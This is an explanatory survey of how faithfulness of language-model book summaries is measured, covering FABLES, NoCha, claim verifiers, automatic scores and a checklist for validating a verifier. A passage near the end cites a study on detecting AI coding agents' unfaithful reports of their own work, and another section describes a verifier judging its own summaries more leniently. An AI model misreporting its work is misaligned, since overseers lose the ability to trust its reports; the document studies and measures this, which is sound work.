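*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, published in August 2025, reports much lower faithfulness than FABLES, but it measures something different. The researchers cut 16 novels, mostly from around January 2025, into passages of about 4,000 tokens. GPT-4o listed each passage's key facts at three levels: the main idea, supporting points and details. It then wrote questions about the passage. The tested models received the whole book and answered each question with a short summary, and GPT-4o judged every sentence of the answer as faithful or unfaithful.

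The main comparison covers six models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Faithfulness varied with the model, the type of question and the level of the key facts that a sentence matched. The lowest and highest scores both came from answers about the plot. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.151 on sentences that matched no key fact, and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.674 on sentences that matched details. Across all sentences, the models scored between 0.446 and 0.642.

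These figures probably understate how faithful the answers were to the books. GPT-4o compared each sentence only with the passage the question was based on, so it could reject a sentence that was true but came from another chapter. The types of error fit this explanation, since about 95% were information that GPT-4o could not find in the passage and only 5% misstated something that was there. In FABLES, annotators who knew the whole book cited lack of support for only about a fifth of the unfaithful claims.

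Even if each question was about one passage, a sentence that drew on other parts of the book would be irrelevant, not unfaithful to the book. GPT-4o's labels matched those of experts in 91.6% of the cases checked, but if the experts worked from the same passages, that agreement doesn't show whether such sentences were faithful to the book.

The recall results are more useful here because they show what models leave out. In answers about the plot, the models included an average of 87% of the main ideas, 52% of the supporting points and 25% of the details. They recalled 31% of the details from the last fifth of a book, compared with 22% to 24% from each of the other fifths. Whole-book summaries also emphasize endings, but in this case the questions directed the models to every part of the book.

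Faithfulness and recall can also move in opposite directions. A version of Qwen 2.5 trained for step-by-step reasoning scored 0.128 higher on faithfulness than the standard version, but 0.069 lower on recall. A study that measured only faithfulness would have found a clear improvement.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, from June 2026, tested more recent models on 695 texts from Chinese web novels. Four automatic methods split the summaries into claims and checked them against the source text. The table gives the average share of supported claims.

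| Writer of the summaries | Supported claims |
|---|---|
| Human editors | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 78.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% |

The methods rejected more than a fifth of the models' claims, but they also rejected about 16% of the editors' claims, and some of those rejections were probably mistakes. The rejection rate therefore doesn't show that more than a fifth of the models' claims were false. The gap of 5 to 7 percentage points between editors and models is more informative, but GPT-5.4 checked the claims for all four methods and may have favored its own summaries, which scored highest among the models.

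For 24 of the novel texts, the researchers also commissioned new human summaries that no model could have seen in training. On a five-point scale, human raters scored these 0.45 points above the models' average for informativeness and 0.38 points above it for faithfulness. The human writers' lead in choosing what to include was therefore at least as large as their lead in accuracy. However, they had only two hours per text, too little to read a full-length novel closely.

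The paper's examples of errors come from abstracts of the paper itself rather than summaries of novels. Each of the five models wrote one abstract, and the researchers found eight errors in total, with at least one in every abstract. Claude Opus 4.6 counted eight linguistic measures instead of seven, and GPT-5.4 named the wrong model as closest to the human summaries. Kimi K2.5 added that GPT and Claude had nearly identical styles, a claim that does not appear in the paper. All of these are specific details in otherwise plausible sentences. The paper also lists reversed causes and changes in the order of events among the errors that remain hard to detect, but it does not measure how often they occur in summaries of novels.

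As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published results in which readers labelled the claims in whole-book summaries by 2026 models. Hicke and colleagues measured emphasis, and Fu and colleagues used models to judge the completeness of summaries by 2025 models. Jiang and colleagues came closest with a human check of GPT-5.6 Sol's notes, but those notes were about short stories.

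## Having a language model check the claims

A verifier takes over the annotator's job: it compares one claim at a time with the book and returns a label. Setting one up involves three steps:

1. Choose what the verifier sees besides the claim.
2. Ask it for a label.
3. Compare its labels with those of people who have read the book.

The third step is essential, because a verifier gives an answer for every claim and its wrong answers look just like its right ones.

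### Choosing the evidence and the question

Kim and colleagues tried four kinds of evidence:

- **Nothing.** The model sees only the claim, which gives a lower bound.
- **Human quotations.** The model sees the passages that the annotator quoted.
- **Retrieved passages.** BM25, a standard search method, ranks passages by the words they share with the claim and gives rare words more weight. The model sees the top five, about 1,100 tokens in all, or little more than 1% of an average book in the test.
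- **The whole book.**

Their prompt asked whether the statement was true or false based on the context provided. It gave no rule for half-true claims or for how much inference to allow. The prompt on NoCha's website covers half-true claims by telling the model to answer "false" if any part of the statement is false. It also asks for a short explanation before the answer, an order that Karpinska and colleagues chose after pilot tests.

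The verifier's prompt needs to use the same rule for inference as the annotators' guidelines. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), a method for checking summaries and tracing their errors, accepts whatever the text strongly implies to a careful reader. The prompt for checking key facts in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* accepts only what a novel excerpt states explicitly. Under that rule, a verifier should reject "Mara blames herself for her brother's drowning", which the annotators would accept. This disagreement would look like the verifier's mistake, although the prompt caused it.

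### The 2024 test on FABLES

Reading a whole book for every claim was expensive, so Kim and colleagues limited the test to seven books that were each under 125,000 tokens and had at least one unfaithful claim. Annotators had labelled 654 of the 723 claims in the test faithful and 69 unfaithful. The test left out 126 claims with partial support and 17 that annotators could not verify. These 143 make up about one in six of the claims about the seven books, and a verifier in real use would have to deal with them.

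| Evidence | Verifier | Faithful claims accepted | Unfaithful claims caught | F1, faithful | F1, unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | GPT-4 Turbo | 19% | 75% | 0.305 | 0.167 |
| Human quotations | GPT-4 Turbo | 52% | 83% | 0.675 | 0.259 |
| BM25 passages | GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | 57% | 0.779 | 0.249 |
| Whole book | GPT-4 Turbo | 93% | 41% | 0.932 | 0.386 |
| Whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 95% | 59% | 0.955 | 0.582 |

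*(The percentages in the first three rows are averages of the published figures for each book. Those in the last two come from the published counts.)*

GPT-4 Turbo rejected too many true claims when it had little evidence, but giving it the whole book led it to accept too many unfaithful ones. It caught twice as large a share of the unfaithful claims with human quotations as with the whole book, but with the quotations it also rejected nearly half of the true claims.

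The quotations probably failed because they gave too little context to show whom or what they were about, which would also keep them from convincing someone who had not read the book. A verifier that cannot connect a quotation with the claim tends to answer "false".

Human quotations gave worse results than retrieval only for faithful claims, though the paper describes them as worse without that qualification. For unfaithful claims, they did slightly better both in these seven books (0.259 against 0.249) and in a separate run on all of FABLES (0.259 against 0.215). Retrieving longer passages improved the results but still caught unfaithful claims less reliably than the best whole-book method.

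### Why an F1 of 0.95 can be worthless

In this test, a program that called every claim faithful would have an F1 of 0.95 on the faithful label. GPT-4 Turbo scored lower, at 0.932, and Claude 3 Opus scored barely higher, at 0.955.

The baseline for the unfaithful label is a program that rejects every claim. Its precision would be 69/723 = 9.5% and its recall 100%, for an F1 of 0.174. GPT-4 Turbo scored lower than this when it had no evidence.

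| Method | F1, faithful | F1, unfaithful | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every claim | 0.950 | 0 | 90.5% | 50% |
| Reject every claim | 0 | 0.174 | 9.5% | 50% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, whole book | 0.932 | 0.386 | 87.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus, whole book | 0.955 | 0.582 | 91.8% | 77.3% |

Ordinary accuracy is just as misleading, because GPT-4 Turbo scores lower than the program that accepts every claim. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faithful claims and the share of unfaithful claims that a verifier identifies correctly, so the program that accepts every claim and the one that rejects every claim both score 50%.

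Precision also falls as summaries improve. Claude 3 Opus flagged 72 claims, of which 41 were unfaithful, so its precision was 57%. Suppose it checked 1,000 claims from a better summarizer, and only 30 were unfaithful. At the same rates, it would catch about 18 of the 30 and wrongly flag about 46 of the other 970, so its precision would drop to 28%.

A verifier can also get the overall score right while being wrong about individual claims. Claude 3 Opus flagged 10.0% of the claims, close to the true 9.5%, because its 31 false alarms nearly cancelled out the 28 errors it missed. These mistakes did not cancel out for every summarizer. GPT-4 had the second-lowest share of unfaithful claims in this sample by the annotators' labels (6.7%), but the second-highest by Claude's (11.7%).

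### Which errors the verifiers missed

Kim and colleagues examined the 28 unfaithful claims that Claude 3 Opus had accepted. For 75% of them, no single passage was enough and rejecting the claim required indirect reasoning. Across the seven books, 62.8% of unfaithful claims required this kind of reasoning.

The difference is only three or four claims, so it is weak evidence by itself. If the 62.8% holds for all 69 claims, Claude 3 Opus would have caught about 22 of the 43 errors that needed indirect reasoning and 19 of the 26 that did not.

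In a broader analysis of the model's mistakes, 23% involved information outside the narrative, 21% involved common-sense reasoning and 13% involved confusion between characters. Such confusion should be common in novels where characters use aliases, such as *Divine Rivals*.

Adding a second verifier would have helped very little. GPT-4 Turbo missed 24 of the 28 errors that the first verifier missed, so counting a claim as suspect if either model flagged it would have caught 45 errors instead of 41. False alarms would have risen from 31 to at least 48, the number GPT-4 Turbo produced alone.

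### NoCha's pairs of true and false claims

NoCha avoids the base-rate problem by pairing each true claim with a false one about the same event or character. It has 1,001 pairs. Readers wrote most of the claims, but about 30% of the pairs include one a model generated. In an example from NoCha's website, about the novel *The Tainted Cup*, the true claim is that Nusis, despite her skills, cannot work out which type of portal a certain key opens. The false claim is that she uses her skills to work it out. The key is actually a cure for poisoning, so there is no portal to identify.

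Each pair has one true claim and one false claim. The verifier labels one claim at a time and gets credit for a pair only if it labels both correctly. A model that always answers "true" gets half of the single claims right but none of the pairs, and one that guesses at random gets 25% of the pairs. The rule also penalizes a verifier that is much better at one kind of claim than the other. A verifier that correctly labels 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones averages 75% on single claims, but it would get only about 54% of pairs right if its errors were independent.

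Pairs also show when a model gets the right answer for the wrong reason. A model might accept the true claim about Nusis only because it names the right characters. It would then accept the false claim too, because that claim names the same characters.

In the original results, from mid-2024, GPT-4o led by judging 55.8% of pairs correctly, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 48.1%. None of the models with downloadable weights beat guessing. In February 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview led with 67.4%, according to Pham and colleagues.

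Karpinska and colleagues put human performance on single claims at 97.4%, because second readers agreed with 148 of 152 labels. If those claims formed 76 pairs, the readers got 72 to 74 pairs right, or 95% to 97%, which is still far above any of the models.

For 121 of the pairs, annotators judged how much of the book a reader needs to check the claims. One or two sentences were enough for 12.4% of these pairs and a longer passage for 39.7%, while 47.9% required reasoning over the whole book. The models averaged 59.8% on the pairs that needed only one or two sentences and 41.6% on those that required the whole book. Their explanations were often inaccurate even when their labels were correct.

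NoCha also compared retrieval with whole-book prompting, using GPT-4o for both. On the about 350 pairs that all the main models had labelled, GPT-4o got 28.9% right with five excerpts, 46.5% with 25, 51.0% with 50 and 58.2% with the whole book. Fifty excerpts covered as much as 39% of a book, so even a search that returned this much text missed information the model needed.

A model that scores well on NoCha may still check summaries poorly. Each false claim in NoCha differs from a true one in a specific detail, while real summary errors include vague claims about themes, half-true sentences and claims about motives that the book leaves open. False claims make up half of NoCha but only about a tenth of the FABLES test, so NoCha scores are a poor guide to how many false alarms a user would have to sort through.

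### A retest with newly generated summaries

Metropolitansky and Larson came closer to real use. They obtained the texts of 22 FABLES books and had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 rewrite the higher-level summaries, keeping every intermediate version. They then extracted 734 claims, reused "faithful" labels from FABLES for 48% of them, and labelled the rest themselves. About 14% of the claims were not fully supported.

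Their method works backwards through the stages of hierarchical merging. For each claim, a model:

1. looks for relevant sentences in the summaries that the summarizer merged last
2. decides whether they support the claim
3. moves to the texts behind those summaries and repeats the check, until it reaches the book.

Suppose a summary says that Mara leaves the island in 1931. The merged summaries and the summary of the relevant chunk give the same year, but in the book her ticket is dated 1934. The method rejects the claim and traces the error to the first round of summarizing. At the final step, the verifier receives the full chunk of the book, not just the selected sentences. This avoids the problem with pronouns that made the FABLES quotations unhelpful.

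The method can be set to reject a claim the first time it finds no support, or only after three failures in a row. For these books, three failures means it has checked both levels of summaries and the book itself.

| Method | Model | Errors caught (of 96) | False alarms (of about 610) | F1, unsupported claims | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing, one failure | GPT-4o | 83 | 105 | 0.58 | 84.6% |
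| Tracing, three failures | GPT-4o | 68 | 22 | 0.73 | 83.6% |
| Retrieval, 15 chunks | GPT-4o | 67 | 102 | 0.51 | 76.5% |
| Whole book | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30 | 59 | 0.32 | 60.8% |
| Whole book | GPT-4.1 Mini | 17 | 8 | 0.28 | 58.2% |

*(Counts and F1 scores calculated from the published percentages. They leave out about 4% of claims, for which a method gave an inconclusive verdict.)*

Tracing with three failures caught about as many errors as retrieval but produced only a fifth as many false alarms. The two tracing settings have nearly the same balanced accuracy, although one gives the user nearly five times as many false alarms to review. Counts are therefore worth publishing alongside any summary measure.

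The whole-book results seem to contradict the earlier tests, in which reading everything beat retrieval. But here the whole-book verifiers and the retrieval verifier were different models, so the gap may be due to the models. The search was also better, matching passages by meaning instead of shared words and returning up to 30,000 tokens, about a quarter of an average book. Metropolitansky and Larson also reported the best of the eight retrieval settings they tried, which inflates the retrieval result. The two earlier tests kept the model fixed, so they are better evidence that a verifier benefits from seeing the whole book. But they used simple keyword search, so they do not show that whole-book prompting beats a good retrieval system.

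Tracing is more limited when a model wrote the summary in one pass, because there are no intermediate versions and the method can only search the book directly. Metropolitansky and Larson designed it to handle such cases, but both of their datasets came from processes with several stages.

#### What these results leave open

All these verifiers date from 2025 or earlier, and the summaries they checked are even older. Much stronger models have since replaced the verifiers, so their scores don't show how many errors a current verifier would catch in a current model's summary, where the remaining mistakes are probably fewer and harder to see. The scores also don't show whether indirect reasoning is still the main obstacle, or whether retrieval still performs worse than prompting with the whole book.

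Newer results from other fields are encouraging. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) tested a detector on AI coding agents' reports on their own work. The detector reached an F1 of 0.889 on unfaithful claims, compared with 0.679 for a simpler baseline. In one case, it correctly distinguished a web page that loads more items when the user clicks a button from one that loads them as the user scrolls. Program code can settle a question like that, but claims about a novel can be harder to check because the text may only hint at the answer, such as why a character left home.

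### Training a verifier on generated claims

Training a verifier for books requires thousands of labelled claims, far more than readers can supply. One shortcut is to give a model a book and ask for pairs of true and false claims. Pham and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 27% of the 52 claims they checked were free of problems. Many repeated another claim, gave away the location of the evidence, or came with an explanation that cited the wrong chapters.

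Their method, CLIPPER, shortens the book first:

1. Claude writes an outline of each chapter, with a synopsis, five to seven major events and a list of characters. Together the outlines are about a tenth as long as the book.
2. GPT-4o writes a summary of the whole book.
3. Claude picks two or three events from the outlines and writes a true claim about them, a false version, and the reasoning for each label. Half of the claims draw on one chapter and half on several.
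4. Claude removes duplicates, and GPT-4o checks the remaining claims against the outlines.

This time 83% of 66 claims were free of problems. Most of the gain came from fewer duplicates and better chapter references. The share of invalid claims hardly changed, from 6 of 52 to 6 of 66. The final check cannot catch a mistake in the outline, because GPT-4o compares the claims with the outline, not the book.

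Pham and colleagues used the resulting claims to train three small models. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model got right before and after training.

| Model | CLIPPER's own test | NoCha |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9 → 76.0 | 16.5 → 32.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.0 → 73.9 | 24.1 → 32.4 |
| ProLong 8B | 34.5 → 75.0 | 16.9 → 32.3 |

The models improved greatly on claims like those in their training data, but on NoCha they ended up only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Pham and colleagues suggest the reason is that readers ask about details that an outline leaves out. A high score on generated claims is therefore poor evidence that a verifier can check real ones.

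The trained models also still erred toward accepting claims. On pairs that drew on several chapters, the Qwen model rejected 37 true claims and accepted 97 false ones. Of the accepted false claims, 43% changed an event and 32% changed a person, for example by saying that the stolen cattle were found with the wrong man.

In *SynClaimEval*, Elaraby and Maheswari (2025) tested which kinds of generated claims are most useful for training. They had GPT-4o write claims from summaries of scientific articles, government reports, meetings and stories, and then trained two small models on those claims. On a test with financial reports, the best mixture of generated and human-written claims raised Llama 3.1 8B's F1 from 0.55 to 0.65, but training on generated claims lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's from 0.66 to between 0.60 and 0.62. Neither came close to GPT-4o, which scored 0.81 without extra training.

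Elaraby and Maheswari found that training on both contradicted and absent claims generally worked better than training on absent claims alone, so labeling the two separately in book summaries is useful for training as well as analysis. They also found that training improved the models' explanations, even where it did not improve their labels. But GPT-4o both wrote the training claims and judged the explanations, so it may have preferred explanations that resembled its own. The documents were also much shorter than novels.

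### When the summarizer and the verifier make the same mistake

A model that misreads a novel when summarizing it may misread it again when checking the summary. If its summary states an unreliable narrator's false alibi as fact, the same model may well mark that claim as correct.

The counts Kim and colleagues published are consistent with this worry. They show how GPT-4 Turbo, given the whole book, judged claims from its own summaries and from those of the other four models.

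| Source of the claims | Faithful claims wrongly rejected | Unfaithful claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's own summaries | 0 of 107 | 3 of 17 (18%) |
| Other models' summaries | 48 of 547 (9%) | 25 of 52 (48%) |

GPT-4 Turbo accepted 121 of the 124 claims from its own summaries, although 17 of the 124 were false. Claude 3 Opus caught 9 of those 17. GPT-4 Turbo may have misread a book in the same way when summarizing it and when checking the claims. Or its false claims may have been harder to refute, because an unusually large share of them had no basis in the book instead of contradicting it. Seventeen claims are too few to tell which explanation is right, but the result is a good reason not to let a model grade its own summaries.

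A verifier from another company reduces the risk but does not remove it. There were still 24 errors that both verifiers missed. Models learn from much of the same text, and some passages mislead most readers.

The same problem can affect the test itself. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines tests made of pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Researchers are tempted to let language models check the labels, although the models under test belong to the same family. The paper finds that this checking makes the tests easier for language models. In a study of books, a researcher who lets a model discard "doubtful" claims from the labelled sample may remove exactly the claims that the verifier would get wrong.

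### Validating a verifier on your own sample

Published scores do not carry over to new models, books or prompts, so anyone relying on a verifier needs to test it on claims that readers have labelled.

1. **Fix the set-up.** Record the model version, the prompt and the evidence it receives. Adjust the prompt on claims from some books and test it on claims from others, since a prompt tuned on the test claims will look better than it is.

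2. **Get enough unfaithful claims.** The precision of the estimate depends on their number, not on the size of the whole sample. With 69 of them, Claude 3 Opus's recall of 59% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. To measure a recall of around 80% to within 10 points takes about 60 unfaithful claims. If a tenth of claims are unfaithful, that means labelling about 600, or 25 summaries of 24 claims each. The true margin will be wider because claims about the same book are related.

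3. **Label accepted claims as well as flagged ones.** Suppose a verifier flags 240 of 2,400 claims, and readers find that 144 of these are unfaithful. Precision is 60%, but recall is still unknown. Readers then label a random 240 of the 2,160 accepted claims and find six that are unfaithful, which suggests about 54 missed errors in all. The estimated recall is 144 / (144 + 54) = 73%. Six is a small number, though, and the true recall could be anywhere from about 55% to 88%.

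4. **Hide the verifier's answers from the readers.** Otherwise they may simply agree with it.

5. **Keep the awkward claims.** Include those with partial support and those that readers could not settle, and report what the verifier does with each kind. A prompt with only two possible answers should have a rule for half-true claims.

6. **Publish the counts.** Give the number of contradicted, absent and partly supported claims that the verifier caught, along with its false alarms. Compare the results with those of a program that accepts every claim and one that rejects every claim.

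7. **Look for shared errors.** Test the verifier on summaries by its own model and by others, and compare the share of errors it catches in each. Readers can also write a few true and false pairs about hidden identities, misleading narrators and late revelations. If the verifier accepts both halves of most pairs, it is probably missing similar errors in the summaries.

8. **Recheck disagreements against the book.** The verifier will sometimes be right and the reader wrong. A second reader should also review some of the claims on which they agreed, because correcting only the disagreements can only raise the verifier's score.

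9. **Correct the overall score.** The share of claims that a verifier flags is not the share that are unfaithful. A standard correction for imperfect tests is:

   estimated error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

Claude 3 Opus flagged 4.7% of the faithful claims (its false alarm rate) and 59.4% of the unfaithful ones (its recall). If it flagged 8% of the claims in a new batch, the estimated share of unfaithful claims would be (8 − 4.7) / (59.4 − 4.7) ≈ 0.06, or 6%. Both rates should come from summaries by the model that wrote the new batch, because Claude's false alarm rate ranged from 2% for Mixtral's claims to 7% for GPT-4's.

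10. **Decide which claims the verifier can handle.** Ding and colleagues suggest leaving the easy cases to automatic detectors and the difficult minority to experts. A verifier might be reliable for names and events but not for motives, in which case readers should continue to label the motives.

11. **Repeat the test after any change.** A new verifier, summarizer or genre can alter both the recall and the false alarm rate. Keeping part of the labelled sample private allows a fair comparison between the old verifier and the new one.

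## How other automatic faithfulness scores compare

Researchers had programs that scored faithfulness automatically before language models could take in a whole novel. These programs compare a summary with its source and return one number. Most come from work on news articles. They differ in what they calculate, how much text they can process and how closely their scores match people's labels.

### How each kind of score works

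SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck are entailment models, trained to decide whether one passage supports another. SummaC pairs sentences from the source with sentences from the summary and scores each pair. Its ZS version averages the scores and its Conv version combines them with a small trained layer, according to Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*. AlignScore is also trained on question answering and summarization. *MiniCheck* used GPT-4 to write realistic errors, then trained small models on them to check every fact in a claim and to combine information from several sentences.

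BARTScore uses a language model called BART to calculate how probable each word of the summary is, given the source and the words before it, and then averages the logarithms of these probabilities. Sentences copied from the source score well because they are very probable, but faithful paraphrases may not score well.

UniEval uses one trained model to answer separate yes/no questions about a summary's coherence, relevance, fluency and consistency with the source. The consistency score is the probability the model assigns to "yes" on the consistency question.

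Question-answering scores turn the summary into a quiz. In the version by Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongSumEval*, a language model writes 4 to 10 questions about the summary and answers them from the summary. It then answers the same questions from the source. If *s* is the similarity of the two answers to a question, the score is:

consistency = (sum of every *s* above 0.6) / (number of questions)

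The table applies this to the invented novel about Mara, the ferry pilot. Similarity here is the F1 score for word overlap between the two answers.

| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the novel | Similarity | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is Mara's job? | ferry pilot | ferry pilot | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| How does her brother die? | he drowns | he drowns at sea | 0.67 | 0.67 |
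| When does she leave? | in 1931 | in 1934 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Where does she settle? | Boston | unanswerable | 0 | 0 |

The score is 1.67 / 4 = 0.42. It depends heavily on wording. If the answers about the date were "in the year 1931" and "in the year 1934", they would share three of their four words, so the wrong date would score 0.75. Ten questions also cannot cover a typical FABLES summary, which has 24 claims.

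The simplest approach is to ask a general-purpose model for one overall verdict. *LongNovel* has models rate a summary's consistency with the text and counts ratings of 0 to 2 as "hallucinated" and 3 to 5 as acceptable. The result does not identify which claim is wrong unless the model also explains its rating.

### Fitting a book into a small window

Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) report in *LongDocFACTScore* that scores built on small language models have to cut off, on average, more than half of a long document. The two sets of scientific papers in their tests averaged about 3,200 and 6,500 tokens. A context window that holds less than half of the longer papers would hold under 3% of an average FABLES book, so the score would compare a summary of the whole plot with only the opening chapter.

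Newer checkers can process more text at once. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck has a window of 32,000 tokens, about a quarter of an average FABLES book. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) extends a trained checker to long documents, but its long test documents had only 8,000 to 24,000 tokens. Only large prompted models can fit a typical novel in one input.

Bishop and colleagues therefore score each sentence against a few relevant passages:

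1. Split the summary and the source into sentences.
2. Convert each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. For each summary sentence, find the three source sentences with the most similar embeddings.
4. Add the sentence before and after each one to make a snippet.
5. Score the summary sentence against each snippet and keep the highest score.
6. Average these scores over the summary.

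For a summary with *J* sentences, where *s*ⱼ is a sentence and *d*ⱼₖ is one of its three snippets:

LongDocFACTScore = (1/*J*) × Σⱼ maxₖ metric(*s*ⱼ, *d*ⱼₖ)

The metric can be any of the scores above; Bishop and colleagues used BARTScore. If the best snippets for three summary sentences score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the summary gets the average, 0.6.

Three snippets were enough in the tests. Agreement with human labels, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.610 with three snippets, 0.605 with one and 0.575 with every sentence in the source. Agreement may have been lower with every sentence because searching more text made it more likely that an unsupported sentence would be matched to a misleading passage.

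### Why the best snippet is not enough

The maximum works for a claim that one passage can settle, such as where a party takes place, but fails for a claim about a gradual change. The table shows invented support scores for two claims about Mara.

| Passage in the novel | "Mara slowly comes to trust the lighthouse keeper." | "Mara never trusts the lighthouse keeper." |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 3: Mara does not trust the keeper and counts his fare twice. | 0.05 | 0.80 |
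| Chapter 14: She lends him a key, then asks for it back. | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Chapter 27: She gives him her brother's letters to keep. | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| **Maximum** | **0.30** | **0.80** |

The first claim is true, but no single passage shows the change, so its best score is low. The second is false, but chapter 3 seems to support it, and taking the maximum discards the conflicting evidence from chapter 27. A longer snippet would help only if it spanned 24 chapters.

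*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a method for checking answers based on retrieved text, and it allows for claims that depend on several chunks. If no single chunk supports a claim, the method checks the claim against the full context before counting it as unsupported. For a novel, this second check could use all the relevant scenes together, in order.

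### A stress test with harmless rewrites

A good score should barely change when a summary is reworded but keeps its meaning. Mujahid and colleagues tested this in November 2025 with six scores: BARTScore, both versions of SummaC, AlignScore, UniEval and MiniCheck. They used human-written texts from three datasets: summaries of science-fiction stories averaging 6,131 tokens, summaries of European court judgments, and answers based on several computer science papers.

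GPT-4o rewrote each text in seven ways. It paraphrased it, simplified the sentences, replaced words with synonyms, used a smaller vocabulary, shortened it, introduced logically equivalent negations, or inserted an unrelated sentence from the source. These are the average scores for the stories, with four of the seven rewrites:

| Score | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Negated | Source sentence added |
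|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| AlignScore | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| MiniCheck | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| UniEval | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.70 |

Scores changed most on legal summaries, where paraphrasing lowered AlignScore from 0.52 to 0.38 and SummaC-Conv from 0.33 to 0.21, while MiniCheck moved only from 0.84 to 0.85. Mujahid and colleagues judged MiniCheck and UniEval the most robust overall, except on negation.

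The added sentence shows how much copying raises BARTScore. The story summaries averaged 12.5 sentences, so one extra sentence would have to score around 0.6 to raise the average from 0.03 to 0.07. Bishop and colleagues also warn that their own score, like other leading ones, is biased toward summaries that copy from the source.

The negation results are less damaging to the scores than they look, because some of the rewrites changed the meaning. One original stated that certain programs learn from observations of fluid dynamics, and the rewrite stated that they do not. MiniCheck and UniEval correctly gave lower scores to such sentences. An automatic check found that 68% of the sentences in the negated story summaries contradicted the originals, compared with 2% to 5% for the other rewrites, though Mujahid and colleagues point out that a sentence can look contradictory even when the whole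 summary keeps its meaning. AlignScore's slight rise on the negated story summaries may be the real failure.

#### Wider context and broad claims

Mujahid and colleagues also varied the size of the snippets. AlignScore averaged 0.10 on the stories when the snippets included no neighbouring sentences, 0.18 with one on each side, and 0.24 with two. MiniCheck rose from 0.11 to 0.19. Both versions of SummaC changed little, which suggests that they rely on close matches between individual sentences.

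Comparing the two experiments shows the largest effect of context. MiniCheck averaged 0.56 on the original story summaries in the rewriting test, where it had the full document, but at most 0.19 on the same summaries when it had only retrieved snippets. The other five scores used snippets in both experiments, and their averages match. Most of MiniCheck's low score with snippets therefore seems to come from missing evidence, which is a serious problem for novels several times longer than MiniCheck's context window.

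But higher scores are not always more accurate. People wrote these summaries, so most of the sentences were probably faithful and deserved high scores. The experiment included no matching set of false summaries, so we can't tell whether wider context would have raised their scores too.

Broad claims also scored lower on stories. The researchers measured breadth by a sentence's average similarity to every sentence in the source. A claim such as "the crew gradually turns against the captain" resembles many passages, but none proves it, as with Mara's growing trust. The effect was stronger for legal judgments but often reversed for the computer science papers, probably because several papers repeated the same general statement.

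All of these results concern how stable the scores are. Mujahid and colleagues did not compare the scores with human labels, and a program that gave every summary 0.5 would have passed their rewriting test perfectly.

### Agreement with people on papers and whole books

Bishop and colleagues compared automatic scores with experts' judgments on two sets of 45 summaries of scientific papers. LongDocFACTScore had a correlation of 0.61 with the judgments on both sets, while BARTScore alone reached 0.39 and 0.49. But the experts saw only two snippets of the paper for each summary sentence, chosen by the same kind of similarity search that LongDocFACTScore uses. If the search missed a relevant passage, neither the experts' judgments nor the score took it into account.

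On 40 summaries from LongEval, whose annotators could consult the entire article, the correlation fell to 0.29. ROUGE-2, which only counts shared word pairs, reached 0.26. Other differences between the datasets may have contributed to the drop, but the LongEval test is closer to checking a summary of a book.

The most relevant comparison uses the FABLES labels. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports Spearman's correlation between several automatic scores and people's faithfulness scores for summaries. This measure compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1.

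| Score | FABLES (whole books) | STORYSUMM (short stories) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (shared words) | −0.20 | 0.25 |
| BARTScore | −0.30 | 0.09 |
| FActScore | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| LongDocFACTScore | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| NarrativeFactScore | 0.47 | 0.43 |

On whole books, BARTScore tended to rank the less faithful summaries higher. Retrieval turned the correlation positive, but it was still weak.

NarrativeFactScore is the team's own method. GPT-4o mini extracts relationships between characters from each scene several times and keeps the ones that recur. It also merges different names for the same character. The method then splits the summary into atomic facts and judges each one against the most similar scene and the three most relevant relationships. Without the relationships, the correlation on FABLES was 0.25. Relationships extracted only once were unreliable and lowered it to 0.19.

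A correlation of 0.47 leaves most of the variation in the human ranking unexplained, though Jeong and colleagues call it strong. Even if they used all 130 FABLES summaries, the 95% interval would run from roughly 0.3 to 0.6. It would be worth having another team test the method with a newer model.

### The 2024 comparison on short stories

For STORYSUMM, Subbiah and colleagues tested whether automatic methods could tell faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. The stories were typically less than a page long, so length was not the main difficulty. The models are from 2023 and 2024, so the results are dated.

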